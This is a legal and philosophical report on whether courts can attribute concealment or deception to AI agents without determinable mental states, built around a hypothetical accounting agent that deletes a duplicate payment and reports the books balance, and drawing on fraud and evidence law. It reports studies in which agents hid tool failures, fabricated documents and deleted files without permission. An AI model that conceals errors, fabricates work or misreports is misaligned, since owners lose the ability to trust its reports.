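# Attributing concealment and deception to AI systems without determinable mental states

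## What do deception, concealment and intent mean, and when is a mental state indeterminable?

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, and concealment means keeping information from someone by hiding it, erasing it or leaving it out. Accounts differ on whether either must be intentional. The law punishes both, most familiarly as fraud, and liability often depends on what someone knew and wanted as well as what they did. Judges and juries can't directly observe the mental element of a crime, called mens rea, so they infer it from conduct. AI systems now leave things out, erase records and misreport their own work, but researchers disagree about whether these systems have beliefs or intentions to infer.

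Suppose the owner of a small company hands its accounts to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agent pays a supplier's $4,000 invoice, then pays it again two days later. At the end of the month, it deletes the second entry from the ledger and tells the owner, who doesn't know about the $4,000 loss, that the books balance.

The report is true in one sense. Bookkeepers enter every payment in two columns, and the books balance when the columns have the same total. Deleting a payment from both columns leaves the totals equal, so the books still balance. But the owner cares whether the ledger matches the bank statement, and it no longer does.

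The example is invented, but agents do behave like this. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 200 tasks to agents running on 11 models and sabotaged the work, for instance by disabling the tool that opens a file. When the agent running on Kimi-k2 could not read the file, it did not report the failure 97.5% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the best performer, the rate was 27.5%. Some agents wrote a fake document and presented it as the one they had failed to download. These models are now old, and another model did the grading, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that every model showed this behaviour. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched for real incidents of covert misbehaviour outside the laboratory. They found nearly 700, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World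 Harm* (2026), including cases where AI systems deleted emails and files without permission. Agents doing accounting are likely to make mistakes they could conceal. On the test described in Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria on a typical attempt.

### Why nobody wrote the deletion

No programmer told the agent to delete the entry. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its numerical parameters to improve the predictions. That text includes the words of honest and dishonest people and fictional characters, and on one hypothesis, which *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises, the model learns to simulate many of them. Further training selects and refines a single character, the helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona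 Pretraining* (2026) describes a messier result, in which the assistant is assembled from fragments of many speakers and may have values that its developers never intended. Developers also reward answers that score well with a grader, often another model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model may learn from this to look convincing to the grader.

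Engineers make an agent by connecting the model to tools, here a payment system and a ledger. The model reads its task and writes a command, ordinary software executes the command and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final report. The owner normally sees only the report. The engineers included a delete command for good reasons, and training gave the model a tendency to produce work that looks finished, but nobody wrote code that connected the two.

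### False statements, half-truths, concealment and silence

The agent would have made a plainly false statement if it had reported that it paid every invoice once, but "The books balance" is closer to a half-truth. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), described half-truths as representations that "state the truth only so far as it goes" while leaving out critical information. Investors had sued Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, because its offering documents did not discuss a coming international cap on sulphur in ships' fuel. They sued under Rule 10b-5(b), a US rule against securities fraud, which the Court unanimously held covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake, who makes a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing and tells a half-truth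 if he says he had dessert.

The deletion differs because it is an act rather than a statement. Judge Motz (2000), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Colton*, explained why such an act can be fraud. Daniel Colton and his business partner had defaulted on a $3.1 million loan. A government agency winding up the lender's affairs agreed to sell the debt for $1.5 million to an apparent outside investor, which was actually a shell company using money from the partner's family trust. On the day of the sale, the two men sold the property to Wal-Mart for $3.59 million. The prosecution conceded that they had made no false statement to the agency and had no independent duty to tell it anything. The court still upheld Colton's conspiracy conviction because he had taken steps to hide who was buying the debt. Motz defined concealment as "deceptive acts or contrivances intended to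 hide information".

Under Motz's definition, whether an act is concealment depends on what was intended. A careful bookkeeper who finds that the software has recorded one payment twice will delete the extra record, and should. If the money really went out twice, deleting the record hides a loss. But if she honestly believes the second record is a duplicate, she has made a mistake and, under Motz's definition, concealed nothing. The log of the agent's actions contains the deletion, but it may contain nothing that shows whether the deletion was concealment.

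Suppose the agent had left both entries in place and said nothing. Silence is usually lawful. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, a Massachusetts case about a house with termites, the court applied a rule of "nonliability for bare nondisclosure". Silence can lead to liability when there is a duty to disclose. *Negligent Nondisclosure* explains that American courts look for that duty in section 551 of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of case law. The duty can arise from the relationship between the parties, or from an earlier or partial statement that would mislead if nobody completed it. A human bookkeeper in charge of an employer's money would struggle to deny such a duty. Software owes no legal duties, so the agent's silence can lead to liability only if some person or company had a duty to disclose.

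The boundaries vary from one law to another. Leaving a required fact out of a registration statement is enough for liability under section 11(a) of the Securities Act, but not under Rule 10b-5(b). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*, the federal false-statements statute covers concealment, and it covers half-truths where there is a duty to speak the truth. New York courts are stricter with plaintiffs than *Colton* would suggest. The New York Appellate Digest's *Cause of Action for Fraudulent Concealment Must Allege a Basis* reports that a court dismissed a concealment claim because the plaintiff had alleged no basis for a duty to disclose.

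### Four levels of fault

Criminal law needs finer distinctions than whether someone "meant it". The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many US states have drawn on, has four levels of fault. If a human bookkeeper replaces the agent in the example, each level fits a different version of it. In every version, the owner ends up believing that the company paid once.

- Purpose: misleading the owner is her "conscious object". She deletes the entry so that he will not find out about the second payment.
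- Knowledge: she is aware that her act is practically certain to mislead him, though that is not why she does it. She wants to clear an error message that is stopping her from closing the month.
- Recklessness: she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It occurs to her that the money may have gone out twice, and she deletes the entry without opening the bank statement.
- Negligence: she should be aware of that risk and is not. She takes the entry for a stray duplicate and never thinks of the bank statement, which any reasonable bookkeeper would have checked.

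For recklessness and negligence the lapse must also be a gross one, well outside what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do. "Intentionally", in the Code, means purposely. Where a criminal law names no level, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. (Securities fraud has its own requirement, scienter: an intent to deceive or, in many courts, recklessness about the truth.)

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require the bookkeeper to have some mental state. Negligence does not, because it is an objective standard that measures her conduct against what a reasonable person would have noticed. The Code also allows strict liability, which has no mental element, for minor violations and where a legislature has plainly chosen it.

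A bookkeeper whose purpose is to conceal something and one who merely knows that her actions will conceal it can leave exactly the same record, a deletion followed by a report. Purpose is harder to establish when an AI agent leaves that record, because everyone agrees that the bookkeeper had a reason, and somebody can ask her what it was.

### The system and the people behind it

Other actors' intent may also be at issue. Under the Code a "person" is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. Software is none of these, so prosecutors will look first at whoever built, sold or used the agent. If the developer's own tests had shown the agent deleting entries that did not match the bank statement, and the developer sold it anyway, that could be recklessness on the developer's part, whatever is true of the agent. If the owner wanted a bank loan and told the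 agent to make the second payment disappear before the bank saw the accounts, the purpose was the owner's and the victim is the bank.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, concludes that someone who helps with another's crime must generally have wanted to further it to be liable, and that knowing about it and carrying on is not enough. The guide contrasts two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, rewrote prostitution adverts so that they would pass moderation, and a jury convicted three of its officers. FedEx had allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial without explaining why. The guide adds that the unpredictability of AI models arguably protects their developers, who can say that they neither knew of nor wanted a particular output.

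The developer's mental state is a separate question from the AI agent's. A court can find the developer reckless without deciding anything about the agent's mind, and proof that the agent had intentions would not show that the developer shared them.

### No mind, no fact, or no proof

Someone who says that an AI system has no determinable intent may mean that it has no mental states, that there is no fact about whether it has them, or that there is a fact but nobody can establish it. People often confuse these claims, but they would lead a court to different conclusions.

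*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a version of the claim that there are no such states, arguing that language models cannot have the intentions that give words their meaning. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, said something similar in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), when it refused copyright for a picture that a computer scientist's software had generated by itself. The court observed that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything", as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) recounts. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes. The appeals court's remark carries less weight than it seems to, because the judges were deciding who can be an author under a copyright statute, not how language models work. But if the remark is right, no AI agent can commit an offence that requires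 intent. No log or expert witness could change that, and a court would have to turn to the people involved or to a rule that requires no mental state.

Many philosophers think this is too hasty. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes beliefs to be representations of how things are and desires to be representations of how things should become, and finds good reasons to attribute both to many AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language agents, which store sentences in a memory that directly shapes their actions. On theories that define belief by its function, those stored sentences may count as beliefs. If the agent's notes recorded that it had paid the invoice twice, and that note led to the deletion, such theories would support saying it believed it had paid twice. But *Can AI systems have free will?* acknowledges that a system's outputs are not generally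 a reliable guide to stable states inside it.

A mental state may also be indeterminable because there is no fact of the matter about it. Smith and his co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, count a system as having a belief to the extent that crediting it with that belief helps to predict its behaviour. Several different sets of beliefs may predict equally well, and then there may be no "ground truth" about which one the system has. Their example is a man who has left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket, but this is harmless because he certainly thinks the card is at home. The indeterminacy may go deeper in a language model, because what the model appears to believe shifts with the context, and researchers dispute what it wants, if it wants anything. There could then be no fact about whether the agent was hiding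 a payment or tidying a ledger, and more evidence would not help a court. A finding of intent would be a choice about how to use the word, and a legislature would do better to make that choice openly, for example by defining intent through the role an outcome plays in producing behaviour.

That leaves the claim that there is a fact about the system's mental state, but nobody can determine it. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the situation, so both would have to be proved.

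The agent would have to have represented both payments when it reported that the books balanced. The paper advises caution with words like "deception" where experiments cannot establish both halves. Smith and colleagues add a further difficulty. An opossum playing dead and a poker player bluffing both create a false belief, but only the player acts because of what the opponent will think. The agent could be deleting whatever fails to match out of a habit left over from training, much as the opossum plays dead.

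For a court, this is an ordinary failure of proof. The side that has to prove intent loses, and in a criminal trial that is the prosecution. But fuller logs or better tools for examining models might change the result in a later case, so a legislator who takes this view has a reason to make companies keep records. A legislator who thinks the agent has no mind, or that there is no fact about what it intended, has much less reason to want records as evidence of intent.

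In this report, a mental state is indeterminable when the available evidence cannot establish whether it is present, regardless of whether there is a fact of the matter. This definition covers the last two claims but excludes the claim that AI systems have no minds, which is a definite answer. The claim about proof is currently the easiest to defend because it doesn't depend on a particular account of what a belief is. Courts already face this problem with human defendants, whose mental states they cannot observe directly.

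## How do courts infer that a person meant to conceal something?

Courts infer what a person meant from what the person did. A judge will doubt a debtor who swears he never wanted to cheat anyone if the debtor gave his house to his brother a week before the trial and went on living in it. Judges and legislators have developed rules for this reasoning in disputes over debts, lost evidence, share prices and card games. The rules all depend on comparing how likely the conduct would be if the person was hiding something with how likely it would be otherwise.

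### Badges of fraud

The best-known catalogue of suspicious conduct comes from *Twyne's Case*, which lawyers usually date to 1601. Hawarde's report from the time, *STAC 5/A23/21r*, dates the hearing to 28 April 1602, in the Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges. A man named Pierce owed money to Twyne and to others. He secretly signed a deed giving Twyne everything he owned, then kept the deed, went on using and selling the goods, and marked his sheep. When an under-sheriff came to seize the goods for another creditor, men acting for Pierce and Twyne beat him and said that everything belonged to Twyne.

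A statute of 1571 let creditors undo transfers that a debtor had made to defraud them. In one case, a debtor named Pierce had given his goods to Twyne by deed. Pierce owed Twyne £1,100, so the deed could have been an honest repayment, but the judges decided that it had "all the badges of fraude". It covered all Pierce's goods, down to the shirt on his back. It carried a false, earlier date, and Pierce alone was a party to it. He kept the document and treated the goods as his own, and nobody else heard of the gift until the under-sheriff arrived. The court fined Pierce and Twyne £200 each for the fraud and a riot together.

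Twyne's Case is weaker authority for inferring intent from conduct than its fame suggests, because the judges also had direct evidence of intent. The scrivener who wrote the deed testified that its purpose was to defraud the other creditors, and Twyne more or less admitted it. The judges also listed intent to defraud as one of the badges of fraud, although the other badges were supposed to prove that intent.

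English courts soon gave the badges more force. According to *The Kansas Uniform Fraudulent Transfer Act*, a creditor who proved certain facts raised a presumption of fraudulent intent, which the debtor then had to rebut. Modern American law is more cautious. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Voidable Transactions Act* (2014), a model statute for the states, lets creditors undo a transfer that a debtor made with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" any of them. Section 4(b) lists eleven factors that a court may consider:

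- The debtor transferred the property to an insider, such as a relative.
- The debtor kept possession or control of it.
- The debtor concealed the transfer.
- Someone had already sued the debtor or threatened to.
- The transfer took substantially all the debtor's assets.
- The debtor absconded.
- The debtor removed or hid assets.
- The debtor received much less than the property was worth.
- The debtor was insolvent, or soon became so.
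- The transfer came shortly before or after the debtor took on a substantial debt.
- The debtor passed the essential assets of a business to a secured lender, who passed them on to an insider.

The drafters adapted the second through fifth factors from the report of *Twyne's Case* by Edward Coke, who had prosecuted it. They dropped another of Coke's badges of fraud, a clause saying that the deed's maker acted "honestly, truly, and bona fide", which honest people also write.

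None of the factors creates a presumption. The creditor must prove intent on the balance of probabilities, and the court should weigh signs of innocence as well. In *Lumpkins v. McPhee* (1955), one of the drafters' examples, a daughter had transferred all her assets to her mother. That looked bad on two counts, but the mother had paid full value and taken possession, and the court let the transfer stand. In *Texas Sand Co. v. Shield* (1964) the debtor had also transferred property to a relative, but for too little money and with a lawsuit pending, and the creditor won. California jurors hear the same caution in the Judicial Council of California's *Factors to Consider in Determining Actual Intent to Hinder, Delay, or Defraud* (2006), which describes the factors as evidence that "may suggest" intent. (A separate doctrine, constructive fraud, lets creditors undo some transfers without proving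 any intent.)

### Lost files and automatic deletion

A debtor who gives away his sheep has at least done something unusual. Companies delete electronic records every day, mostly for dull reasons, so a deletion alone reveals little. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which judges have applied in its present form since December 2015, governs what happens when a party to a lawsuit loses electronic information that it should have kept. As the e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* sets out, a judge has to work through several questions:

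1. Could the party reasonably foresee litigation, so that it had a duty to preserve the information?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is the information gone for good, with no copy or substitute elsewhere?
4. Did the party act with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information's use in the litigation?

If the answers to the first three questions are yes and the loss has harmed the opponent, the judge can order measures to cure the harm, such as letting both sides present evidence to the jury about what was lost. The judge can take severe measures only if the answer to the fourth question is also yes. These are presuming that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, or ending the case in the opponent's favour.

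Before imposing the severe measures, a court infers the party's intent from the loss of the files, then infers from that intent what the files contained. The committee that drafted the rule defended the second inference by arguing that people who destroy evidence to keep it out of court probably expect it to hurt them. A careless party may have lost files that would have helped it, so the committee rejected a line of cases that had allowed the presumption for negligence or gross negligence. Allman (2024) calls the requirement "specific intent", which is close to purpose in the Model Penal Code. But as Troutman's *Spoliation Rule Remains Ambiguous Despite Amendments* points out, the rule does not specify how judges should evaluate a party's intent. Judges therefore have to infer it from the circumstances, much as the Star Chamber did.

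Automatic deletion makes the first inference harder. If a company's email system erases every message after 90 days, nobody chooses which messages disappear, and most employees never think about it. When the committee wrote an earlier version of the rule in 2006, it remarked that computers often overwrite information without their operators' "specific direction or awareness", which does not happen to paper. Except in exceptional circumstances, that version barred sanctions under the rules for information lost through the routine, good-faith operation of a system. The 2015 version has no such bar, and routine operation is now one factor in deciding whether the party took reasonable steps.

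A company that expects a lawsuit may have to suspend automatic deletion, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. The 2006 committee warned that a party may not leave the system running "in order to destroy specific stored information" that it must preserve. The judge therefore has to look for intent in the human decision to leave it running. If the company forgot to suspend deletion, the loss is negligent. If its manager suspended deletion for every mailbox except his own, the judge has reason to suspect him, even though the software erased the messages on the same schedule in both cases.

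### Misleading investors

Investors who claim damages under Rule 10b-5, the securities fraud rule in the *Macquarie* case, must prove scienter. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that negligence is not enough. Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, had persuaded customers to invest in high-yield escrow accounts that did not exist, and kept the money. The fraud came to light in 1968, when he killed himself and left a note calling the accounts "spurious". Nay had forbidden anyone else to open his mail, even when he was away. His customers sued the brokerage's auditors, Ernst & Ernst, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered the mail rule and then the fraud.

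The customers accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence" and said expressly that they were not alleging fraud. That concession lost them the case, because the Court held that a claim for damages requires an "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". The auditors could not have been hiding a scheme they had failed to notice, however bad their audit was. The Court left open whether recklessness could ever be enough.

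In 1995 Congress made scienter harder to allege. Shareholders must now state particular facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter before their case can proceed, often without having seen the company's internal documents. Appeals courts disagreed about what a strong inference required. According to *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2007), two of them accepted either a "motive and opportunity" to commit fraud or strong circumstantial evidence of recklessness or conscious misbehaviour.

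The Supreme Court interpreted the phrase in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007). Shareholders of Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, alleged that its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, had told investors that demand was strong when he knew it was falling. Under Justice Ginsburg's opinion, a judge deciding whether such a case may continue assumes that the alleged facts are true, considers them all together, and then compares the inference of fraud with the innocent explanations. The case may continue only if the inference of fraud is "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference".

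Tellabs argued that Notebaert had no motive, because the shareholders did not allege that he had sold any shares while the price was high. The Court replied that personal gain may weigh heavily in favour of scienter, but a complaint can succeed without it. The shareholders also accused Tellabs of "channel stuffing", or flooding its customers with products they did not want. Tellabs answered that a company may legitimately offer discounts to encourage early orders, and that the complaint did not make clear whether the stuffing Notebaert knew about was legitimate. The Court agreed that such ambiguities count against the shareholders, though a judge must still weigh them with everything else.

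Justice Scalia thought the test too generous to shareholders because it lets a case proceed when the guilty and innocent explanations are equally compelling. He asked whether anyone would say there was a "strong inference" that B stole a jade falcon from a room that only A and B could enter. Ginsburg answered that the falcon's owner and the police would find the inference strong enough to investigate. Her answer suits a decision about whether a lawsuit may go forward, which is all that *Tellabs* governs, but it would be a poor reason to find B liable at the end of a trial.

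Justice Stevens, dissenting, doubted that judges always need to compare explanations. In his example, a known drug dealer leaves a building straight after a drug deal, carrying a suspicious package, and a judge can immediately draw a strong inference that the dealer was involved. But that inference is strong because an innocent errand at that moment would be such a coincidence, so Stevens had also compared explanations, only quickly.

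### Suspicion and sincere belief

People sometimes suspect the truth and deliberately avoid learning it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Hong Kong company Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied it. Pentalpha bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where SEB's products carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying, and the lawyer found none. Pentalpha supplied its fryers to Sunbeam for sale in the United States, where SEB held a patent. SEB sued Pentalpha for actively inducing Sunbeam to infringe it (Justia, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A*).

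Liability depended on whether Pentalpha knew that the sales infringed a patent. In *Global-Tech Appliances*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed wilful blindness to stand in for that knowledge if the defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The justices rejected as too weak the lower court's test, which required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", according to the National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement*. Pentalpha still lost under the stricter test. Its decision to copy the fryer was evidence that it thought the technology valuable, and its silence towards its own lawyer was hard to explain except as a way of avoiding bad news.

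The majority reasoned, in a passage Day Pitney quotes, that people who blind themselves in this way "in effect have actual knowledge" of the facts. Justice Kennedy dissented on this point, and he was right that suspecting something is not the same as knowing it. The doctrine treats the two alike because it judges people who deliberately avoid confirming a suspicion to be as blameworthy as people who know. But the court must still examine the defendant's mind, because it has to find both a belief and a deliberate effort to avoid confirming it.

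English law separates what a person believed from whether the person acted honestly. Maitland Chambers' *Ivey v Genting Casinos (T/A Crockfords Club)* (2017) recounts how the gambler Phil Ivey won £7.7 million at Punto Banco, a form of baccarat, and Crockfords casino refused to pay. Ivey had used edge-sorting. He and a companion had noticed tiny irregularities in the pattern on the backs of the cards, and they feigned superstition to persuade the dealer to turn the valuable cards round so that Ivey could recognise them later. He described this openly in court and sincerely thought it was fair play.

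The UK Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A court first finds out what the defendant knew or believed about the facts, then asks whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest given those beliefs. The belief need not be reasonable, but an unreasonable one is harder to credit. Mondaq's *Dishonesty at the Cutting Edge* quotes the judges as saying that reasonableness is "often in practice determinative" of whether the defendant really held the belief. The judges also discarded an older requirement that the defendant have realised that ordinary people would think the conduct dishonest. Ivey lost because his view of his own honesty didn't matter. In 2020 the Court of Appeal confirmed in *R v Barton* that the same test applies in criminal cases.

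The human bookkeeper would pass this test if she honestly believed the second entry was a duplicate. If she knew that the money had gone out twice but thought that sparing the owner bad news was normal practice, the second step counts against her. The second step is objective, but a court must decide what she believed before applying it.

### Inference is not presumption

Lawyers used to repeat a maxim that people intend the natural consequences of their acts. Although the maxim is a useful rough observation, treating it as a legal rule is dangerous because it can relieve the prosecution of proving intent. David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman in Montana but denied acting purposely or knowingly, the mental state the charge required. The judge told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts.

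In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this instruction was unconstitutional. A juror might have thought that the presumption was binding, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. Either reading would undermine the rule that the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A jury may still infer intent from conduct. If prosecutors charged the bookkeeper with fraud, they could argue that someone who deletes a payment usually wants to hide it. The jurors could accept that argument, but the judge could not tell them that the law presumes an intent to hide the payment.

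### The arithmetic of the inference

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what the jurors would be doing if they agreed. Courts do not ask jurors to calculate, and every number here is invented. Suppose that the money has gone out twice and that, before anyone looks at the ledger, the probability that the bookkeeper is trying to hide the loss is 0.2. If she is hiding it, the chance that she deletes the second entry is 0.6, because she might hide it in some other way. If she is not, the chance is 0.05. The owner then finds that she did delete it:

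Probability of hiding, given the deletion = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 0.75

Of 100 bookkeepers in this position, 20 are hiding the loss, and 12 of those 20 delete the entry. Of the 80 who are hiding nothing, 4 also delete it. So 12 of the 16 bookkeepers who delete the entry are hiding the loss.

A probability of 0.75 would be enough in an ordinary civil case, where the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. It falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a jury that convicted all 16 bookkeepers would convict 4 who had hidden nothing.

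The result depends heavily on how likely an innocent bookkeeper is to delete the entry. If the accounting software often creates duplicates and an innocent bookkeeper would delete the entry 30% of the time, the probability that this bookkeeper was hiding the loss is only 0.33. Evidence about the software could therefore matter more than evidence about the bookkeeper. The result also depends on the starting figure. If only 2 bookkeepers in 100 would hide such a loss, the original deletion rates give a probability of about 0.2.

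Suppose she also told the owner that she had checked the bank statement when she had not, and that this lie is four times as likely if she was hiding the loss as if she was not. This raises the probability again, from 0.75 to about 0.92. Badges of fraud accumulate in the same way, but multiplying is valid only if each fact adds something new. Anyone who wants to keep a deed secret will probably store it at home, so a court that treated Pierce's secrecy and his possession of the deed as two independent badges would count some of the same evidence twice.

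*Tellabs* is also ambiguous about whether a judge should compare fraud with each innocent explanation separately or with all of them combined, since Ginsburg's wording is "any opposing inference". Suppose a judge puts the probability of fraud at 0.4, of an honest mistake at 0.3 and of excessive optimism at 0.3. Fraud is more compelling than either innocent explanation, but the executive is probably innocent, because the two explanations have a combined probability of 0.6.

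The meaning of "innocent" depends on the law. If a statute requires purpose, a reckless bookkeeper belongs among the 80 who were not hiding the loss, even though she is at fault. Reckless people delete many entries, so counting them as innocent makes purpose harder to prove.

### What the inference takes for granted

The calculation works only if four things are true of the person.

Conduct is evidence of concealment only if it is more likely when the person wants to hide something than when they don't, for example with a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.05. If it is equally likely either way, it is worthless as evidence, however suspicious it feels. Protestations of good faith, which Coke treated as a badge of fraud, fail this test. The negligent loss of files fails it too, which is why Rule 37(e) does not let a jury infer from such a loss that the files would have hurt the party that lost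 them.

The person must also have known the truth, or at least strongly suspected it. Nobody can try to hide a second payment that she has never noticed. The auditors in *Hochfelder*, who had not noticed the fraud, are the clearest example. In *Tellabs*, the shareholders used 27 confidential sources to show what Notebaert knew. The first step of the *Ivey* test is to establish what the person actually knew or believed. Wilful blindness relaxes the knowledge requirement slightly.

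Courts also assume that people's goals are stable enough to explain more than one of their acts. Pierce's false date, his secrecy and his marking of the sheep were suspicious together because a single aim, keeping his property from his creditors, explained all three. The instruction in *Tellabs* to weigh the allegations collectively depends on the same assumption. If Pierce's goals had changed from day to day, his later conduct would have been poor evidence of why he had signed the deed.

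Finally, the court must rule out innocent explanations, or at least show that they are unlikely. The judge in a Rule 37(e) case asks whether a flood or a software failure destroyed the files. The judge in a debt case asks whether the relative paid a fair price. Defendants usually contest this point hardest, and they can testify, produce emails and be questioned about both. If the bookkeeper explains that she always deletes duplicates at the end of the month, the owner can check whether she did so in March.

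### Where the probabilities come from

In a real trial, jurors use what they already know about people to estimate how often guilty and innocent bookkeepers delete entries, usually without noticing, because nobody measures it. The Star Chamber judges likewise knew that people like to keep what they own and seldom look after another man's flock for nothing. Hawarde records no witness explaining to them that a man who has truly given away his sheep stops marking them.

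The modern rules draw on the same knowledge. Rule 37(e)'s drafters cited no survey to show that litigants destroy evidence that hurts them more readily than evidence that helps them, and Ginsburg needed none to say that personal gain can point to fraud. They could rely on common knowledge because judges, jurors and defendants all need money, fear disgrace and remember what they did recently.

Common knowledge can also mislead. Once a company has collapsed, its executives' earlier optimistic statements look like lies, a mistake in reasoning that American judges call "fraud by hindsight". Parents give property to their children for many reasons besides cheating creditors, and the official comments to the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act note that courts have not treated a transfer to a relative as sufficient proof of intent to defraud without other evidence. Evidence about the particular defendant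 can correct such errors, but jurors also use common knowledge to interpret that evidence, since they judge whether an excuse is plausible by asking what people in that position normally do.

Without this knowledge, little of the case against the bookkeeper would remain. A court would still have the deletion and the false report, but no reason to prefer 0.6 and 0.05 to 0.3 and 0.3. With the second pair, the probability that she was hiding the loss stays at 0.2, as it was before anyone opened the ledger.

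## Whose intent counts when a company or its software acts?

Jurors judge a bookkeeper using what they know about people, but many defendants are companies. A company has no mind to examine, yet juries convict companies of crimes that require intent, and investors sue them for fraud. Attribution, a legal rule that treats one actor's conduct, knowledge or intent as another's, makes this possible. Judges have begun to use similar rules when software makes a trade or writes a statement. If those rules worked for AI agents, a court could judge an agent's deletion by some person's intent without determining the agent's own.

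To try them out, suppose that the owner in the earlier example hires an accountancy firm, which runs the agent and sends him the agent's monthly report. As before, the agent pays the $4,000 invoice twice, deletes the second entry and reports that the books balance. The owner wants to know whether the firm has deceived him.

### Employees, officers and collective knowledge

Under the basic rule, respondeat superior, an employer is liable for what employees do in the course of their jobs. For deliberate wrongs, the employee must also have been trying to further the employer's goals, as Judge Posner explained in the Seventh Circuit's *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (2008). His example was an embezzler who hides his thefts, so that the company unwittingly overstates its assets to investors. The company has not committed fraud because the embezzler, though he lied on purpose, did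 it for himself.

If a human bookkeeper at the accountancy firm deleted the entry to spare the firm a complaint, her intent would count as the firm's. This rule is harder to apply to the agent because software is not an employee. Even a court that treated it as one would have to decide whether it deleted the entry to further the firm's goals, and nobody can establish the agent's purpose.

In a large company, there may be no single employee who knows enough to be guilty. The leading case on this problem is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). American banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller between two and four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with a single bundle of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none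 of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

The trial judge told the jurors that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know at work. If three employees each know a different part of the reporting rule, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that jurors could then convict it just for poor internal communication. The First Circuit upheld the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into small pieces and should not escape liability just because no single employee had put them together. The bank's conviction stood, although McDonough and two head tellers were acquitted.

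The judge added up only the employees' knowledge, so the case does not allow a court to assemble a guilty mind from innocent parts. The crime also required wilfulness. To establish it, the jurors had to find either that an employee wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties, judging by how it trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings. The employees were not especially innocent either. A former teller testified that a head teller had deliberately skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

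When *Tellabs* came back from the Supreme Court, the Seventh Circuit refused even to add up what different employees knew. The shareholders had accused both the company and its chief executive of fraud. Judge Posner wrote, "Intent to deceive is not a corporate attribute." He imagined a clerk who accidentally overstates the company's earnings and senior managers who repeat the figure to investors in good faith. The managers may have been careless, but the company has no scienter.

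Posner accepted that a group can have an intention. Judges who agree on a decision have one, he pointed out, even if they disagree about some of the reasons. But he objected that information in a company passes through many people, so an announcement can be false without anyone having committed fraud. Combining everyone's contribution would then give the company "a state of mind that none of its employees had". He thought a court should look instead at the officials who made or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it.

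The case against Tellabs went ahead even under that rule. According to the complaint, the company's largest customer had halved its orders for Tellabs's main product, and Tellabs had not shipped a single unit of the successor it was advertising as available. It had also rented extra storage for products customers were returning, which made an innocent explanation of the channel stuffing hard to believe. Posner thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that the managers had merely been careless. He added that shareholders need not always name the guilty official. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs and the real number was zero, whoever approved the announcement would have known it was false.

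The two approaches can give different answers about the accountancy firm. Suppose a junior has seen both payments on the bank statement, a technician has seen the deletion in the agent's log, and the partner who approves the report has seen neither. If a court combines what they know, the firm counts as knowing that its report hides a loss. Under Posner's rule, the firm has no scienter, because the partner was at worst careless. Posner's rule suits fraud better, since nobody at the firm misled the owner deliberately or recklessly. Collective knowledge makes more sense for duties like the bank's, where the company's failure to put the facts together is much of what it did wrong.

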